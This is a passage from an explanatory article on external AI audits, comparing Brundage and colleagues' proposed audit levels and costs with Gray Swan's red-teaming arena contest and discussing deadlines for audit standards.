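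Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests several versions of a system through its interface, can switch safety filters on and off, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. The second level takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more and relies much less on what the company says about itself. The top two aim to detect deliberate deception and aren't yet feasible.

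An arena covers a fair part of the technical work at the lowest level. It also lasts weeks and gives testers access to models through an interface, and the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest matches the bottom of the price range. But an arena covers almost none of the work on the organisation, so by this definition a company couldn't meet its commitment by entering a contest, even one much more independent than Gray Swan's.

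Gray Swan could still contribute to an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire specialists for skills they lack, and few organisations can call on thousands of experienced attackers. The lead auditor would choose the versions to test, approve the scenarios and own the findings, so the developer would lose most of its chances to influence the test. The auditor would also disclose Gray Swan's ties to the developer. A lead role for Gray Swan would be much harder to justify while it sells security products to the companies being audited.

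Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Brundage and colleagues say audits need meaningful standards to measure a company against. Until then, an auditor that starts work in early January will have to rely on the company's own policies, the law and existing test results. Arena scores will be among the easiest of these to obtain, and the auditor will need to avoid giving them too much weight.
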